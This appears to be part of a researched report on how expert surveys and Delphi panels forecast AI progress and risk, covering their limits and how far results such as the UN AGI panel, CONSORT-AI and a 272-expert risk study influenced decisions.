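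AI has been progressing faster than the panel expected. In the spring survey, members forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best system managed an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Scores like this jump when a new model appears, so one early result is weak evidence that the panel underestimates progress. But the institute had already concluded from other benchmark results,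 in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Carefully run panels can also include confusing questions. Early in the LEAP project, members had to say what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030. Critics pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute had presented these shares as if they were probabilities. A member who expects a quarter of colleagues to choose "rapid", and is certain that most will choose "moderate", would answer 25 per cent for "rapid" while seeing almost no chance that it will be the most common choice. The institute revised its report, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. A pilot round in which people explained their answers might have caught the problem earlier.

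### What structure costs

The most obvious drawback of structured elicitation is that its panels are small. If 1,489 people were a random sample, a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. For RAND's panel of 24 on legal measures, it would be about 20 points. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute on how AI might speed up its own development, METR (2025) surveyed 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The margin for the 8 experts would be about 35 points.

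Dropout can distort results more than it seems to. For their third survey, the AI Impacts organisers worked out the worst case, in which the 5 per cent who left early and another 5 per cent who skipped the extinction question were all the least worried. The true median would then have been the 45th percentile of the answers they received, which was still 5 per cent. In the 272-expert study, 58 of the 272 experts left before the end. If they were all the least worried, the true median would be at about the 36th percentile of those who stayed, which could be very different from the reported median. Short surveys can lose people as well. About a third of the Council on Foreign Relations' respondents answered only the first two of its four sections.

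The drawback of structured elicitation is pressure to conform, which a one-shot survey avoids completely. However, the Persuasion Tournament suggests that people with firm opinions easily resist that pressure.

Writing up the results delays them more than running several rounds does. The 272-expert study took three months to run its three rounds and another seven to publish. The fourth AI Impacts survey had a single round, but its results appeared 21 months after the researchers answered, by which time their opinions may well have shifted again. The Council on Foreign Relations published six weeks after closing its survey. An organiser who wants current answers would save more time by publishing quickly than by dropping a round.

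### Which method suits which question

Nobody has settled whether structure makes forecasts about AI more accurate. The institute's panel could test this by giving a random half of its members a second round on questions that resolve within a year, then scoring both halves' forecasts. Until the question is settled, the case for structure rests mostly on clearer questions and recorded reasons, whose value depends on what one wants to know.

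| Question | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What do AI researchers as a whole think, and how is that changing? | Large one-shot survey, repeated with the same wording | Known invitation list, known response rate, small sampling error |
| Does the wording drive the answer? | One-shot survey with randomly assigned versions | Only random assignment separates the question from the people |
| How far will AI get on a given test within a year or two? | Repeated panel or forecasting team, with scores | Answers come due soon enough to show who was right |
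| How likely is one step in an attack that specialists have seen? | Small panel with two rounds and discussion | Some members know things the others can learn |
| What should a checklist or standard contain? | Delphi with a consensus threshold set in advance | Agreement is part of the aim |
| What are the opposing positions on a policy, and why? | Policy Delphi | Reasons matter more than the number of people behind them |
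| Which dangers has nobody listed yet? | Workshop | Participants can change the question |
| How likely is an AI catastrophe this century? | Survey for the spread of opinion, small panel for the reasons | No method has a track record here, so the spread says more than the median |

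## How the results have been used

In May 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told a *New York Times* columnist that he had read the scenario *AI 2027*, but he named no policy that it had changed. A result has had a real use only if someone made a decision because of it or relied on it to defend one. Such use is hard to establish because officials seldom explain what persuaded them, and most claims of influence come from the people who ran the exercise.

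### The UN panel on AGI

The Millennium Project claims that its Real-Time Delphi on governing AGI led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask Jerome Glenn, the project's chief executive, to form and chair an expert panel on AGI.

The Council is made up of former Presidents of the General Assembly and can't make decisions for the UN. David Wood, who co-wrote the project's AGI scenarios, compared it to Britain's House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on his blog, dw2. When the panel's report came out, the Indian broadcaster NDTV presented it as a UN warning under the headline *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*.

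The Council's *Bratislava Declaration* (2025), which Slovakia had circulated as a General Assembly document, confirms part of the project's account. Fourteen former presidents met in April 2025, welcomed the panel's interim report and asked their chairman, Han Seung-soo, to send the final one to the Assembly's President. The declaration credits Han with appointing the panel and doesn't mention the Delphi. A Korean article listed in The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) reports that Han invited Glenn to Korea in October 2024. The study may have brought Glenn to Han's attention, but only the project says so.

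The panel had nine members, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At least three of the nine (Glenn, Russell and Mariana Todorova) had contributed to the project's own study. They warned that AGI could arrive within the decade, and recommended:

- a special session of the General Assembly on AGI
- a global observatory to track progress and give governments early warning
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
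- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a study of whether a UN AGI agency is feasible

Some items on the list, such as a convention and proof of safety before a licence, resemble what the Delphi's participants supported. But the list omits the off switch and the participants' favourite governance model, the TransInstitution. The panel's evidence on the speed of AI progress came from other sources, including METR's measurements and the International AI Safety Report, which are cited in the Dutch translation published by The Millennium Project (2025).

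Campaigners have also cited the Delphi directly. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, an article about a letter calling for a special session and a UN convention, mentions that the Delphi's participants rated a mixed system of people and AI highest. The letter, however, expressed hope for a specialised UN agency, a model that fewer than half of the Delphi's raters thought would be highly effective.

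### What the UN has done since

In September 2025 Glenn and Todorova argued for the special session at a meeting of the former presidents, and discussed AGI with Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's new President (The Millennium Project, 2025). Glenn briefed the former presidents again in May 2026, and his presentation, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), still listed the session on a slide headed "For Discussion".

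On another slide, Glenn told them that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction because people fail to control AI. The slide credits a "Center for Human Technology survey", but the figure seems to come from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning group, had popularised the figure. Only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents answered this version of the question, which also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power short of extinction.

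In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the members. Secretary-General António Guterres credited the idea to an earlier High-level Advisory Body on AI, in remarks the UN published as *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. That body had also polled experts, as described in an annex to its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. But it had already proposed regular scientific assessments in its interim report of December 2023, before the poll, so the poll can at most have supported the idea.

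The scientific panel's 40 members work in seven groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the groups draft, the whole panel meets weekly, and everyone has to agree. Members do not give anonymous ratings. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, told the Assembly that consensus has a drawback, and that the findings would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Bengio suggested that the panel might later create a way to consult outside experts, which would give it an opportunity to use structured elicitation.

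None of the seven groups deals specifically with AGI. Glenn's slides quote Bengio as calling this unfortunate and saying that most members worry more about present harms, inequality and human rights. An opinion article in Fair Observer, *The UN’s New AI Panel* (2026), urged the UN to make AGI the panel's main focus and to give its members the AGI panel's report. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies need political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility. This gives some support to the UN's choice, since member states appointed the scientific panel, while one man appointed Glenn's.

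The scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and its first full assessment is due in 2027. The panel has no AGI group, but the subject of catastrophe has still come up. In Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*, Bengio says science can't guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The Delphi probably helped to produce the panel and its report, but it has not visibly changed a decision by the UN itself.

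### Clinical guidelines in the journals

In medicine, researchers can compare published trials with the CONSORT-AI checklist, which gives better evidence of its use than claims of influence do. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) examined 65 trials published after the guideline and found that the median trial met 90 per cent of the requirements. Trial reports still often left out the version of the algorithm, how to access the AI or its code, and where to find the protocol.

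Only ten of the 65 reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI, and only three of the 52 journals explicitly endorsed or required it. Many journals ask for the general CONSORT checklist, which may explain some of the good reporting. If most authors reported 90 per cent of the items without mentioning the AI checklist, much of that information would probably have appeared anyway.

An earlier review, *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022), gives a much worse impression. It found that none of 41 trials met every CONSORT-AI standard. In 38 of them the researchers didn't assess poor or missing input data, and in 38 they didn't analyse the AI's errors. Most of these trials predate the guideline or appeared soon after it, but the two reviews' headline results don't show that compliance has since improved, because a trial that meets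 90 per cent of the items would still fail to meet every one. Several of the guideline's organisers also co-wrote the 2024 review.

CONSORT-AI has changed some decisions, since three journals adopted it and ten research teams reported using it. No other exercise on AI has as clear a record of use. Scoring trials from before and after 2020 in the same way, and comparing journals that require the checklist with similar ones that don't, would help show whether it made trial reports more complete.

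### Nuclear launch decisions

RAND's participants debated in 2017 whether leaders would let computers influence decisions about nuclear war, and governments have since taken positions on the question. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

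Neither statement refers to the RAND or SIPRI workshops. This is weak evidence against the workshops' influence, because diplomatic statements rarely cite sources and RAND's guests included Pentagon and State Department officials. But the idea of keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons is much older than the workshops, so governments didn't need them to arrive at it.

The statements also don't address much of what concerned the workshop participants. Biden and Xi's statement covers the decision to launch, but an AI that seems able to find missile launchers could frighten a rival into launching early even if people make every decision on both sides. The 2022 commitment also covers the information that leaders receive, but not what an opponent fears. The workshops' visible influence has been mainly on other experts' work, such as SIPRI's citation of RAND.

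### Press reports of the 272-expert study

Each percentage in the risk study was an average of the panel's beliefs about one risk in one scenario, and a catastrophe could mean $100 billion of losses without any deaths. The official press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), gave both scenarios and the loss threshold, and warned readers not to combine the figures. Articles in the trade publications TechTarget and IDM also included the threshold and the results with mitigations. IDM reported that two employees of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia were on the panel, but did not mention that the bank had paid for the study.

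Other accounts reported the conditions less faithfully. The table compares wording from the University of Queensland (2026), which co-ran the study, with four news articles: Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) and NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*.

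| Source, 2026 | Wording | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| University of Queensland, 5 June | At least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes "from AI" | Turns 18 separate figures into one |
| Axios, 24 July | A 12 per cent chance that dangerous capabilities lead to catastrophe | The figure assumes mitigations, which the sentence omits |
| Axios, 27 July | A "one-in-five chance" of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions | Merges two risks, omits financial losses, and treats gaining a capability as the harm |
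| International Business Times, 29 July | "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities" | Turns an average probability into a share of the experts |
| NDTV Profit, September | A 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities | Keeps the threshold but not the scenario |

The two Axios articles appeared three days apart. The first figure assumed mitigations and the second didn't, so a reader who saw both could easily think that experts had almost doubled their estimate in a weekend. MIT News clarified the first figure in its summary by adding "with mitigation efforts to reduce risk" in square brackets.

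The *International Business Times* headline probably understates the panel's concern. Anyone who gave even one point out of 100 to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities thinks it could happen, and probably far more than a fifth of the panel did so. The mistake is understandable, since the study's own website contained a similar one.

Some press errors made the findings sound worse and others made them sound milder. Conditions that take a clause to explain were lost most easily. Organisers could keep them in the coverage by putting the scenario and the threshold into the sentence they expect journalists to copy.

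### Companies and regulators

Evidence that decision-makers have used the results is harder to find. TechTarget attributes a recent US executive order on early government access to advanced models to a cybersecurity scare, after reports of how quickly Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws. The panel had also rated cyberattacks among the most severe risks, but that doesn't show that anyone in the White House had consulted its ratings. MIT Sloan presented the study to business leaders as a way to sort through the risks, but that doesn't mean any of them have used it.

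The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, asks companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harms. Companies can draw on expert panels and forecasts, but they can give their estimates in words, so they can comply without eliciting numerical probabilities.

AI developers' safety policies mostly set thresholds by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, rather than by the estimated chance of harm. A benchmark or laboratory trial can show whether a model has crossed such a threshold. SaferAI's panels estimate what happens after a model crosses one, but SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers. So far, these estimates seem to have informed research papers more than decisions to release or withhold a model.

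### Grant makers and forecasting teams

Grant makers have the most obvious reason to use forecasts of catastrophe, since they must decide how much to spend on preventing it. The FTX Future Fund, part of the foundation that supplied questions for Samotsvety's 2022 survey, published its own probabilities in September 2022 in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change them substantially, because a change could redirect a great deal of its money.

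The FTX Future Fund put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20 per cent, while Samotsvety put the chance of AGI within 20 years at 32 per cent. The Fund put the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 at 15 per cent, compared with Samotsvety's 38 per cent, though the Fund counted only catastrophes from loss of control. It evidently hadn't adopted Samotsvety's figures. Two months later FTX collapsed and the Fund closed, so nobody learned whether the forecasts would have influenced any grants.

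Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) kept funding AI safety work after the superforecasters it had paid to review Carlsmith's report estimated a much lower risk than he had. It may still have taken their review into account, because the same large grants could be justified whether the chance of losing humanity's future was 1 per cent or 10 per cent. A lower forecast would change the budget only if it fell below the level at which the money would do more good elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy did not publish that level.
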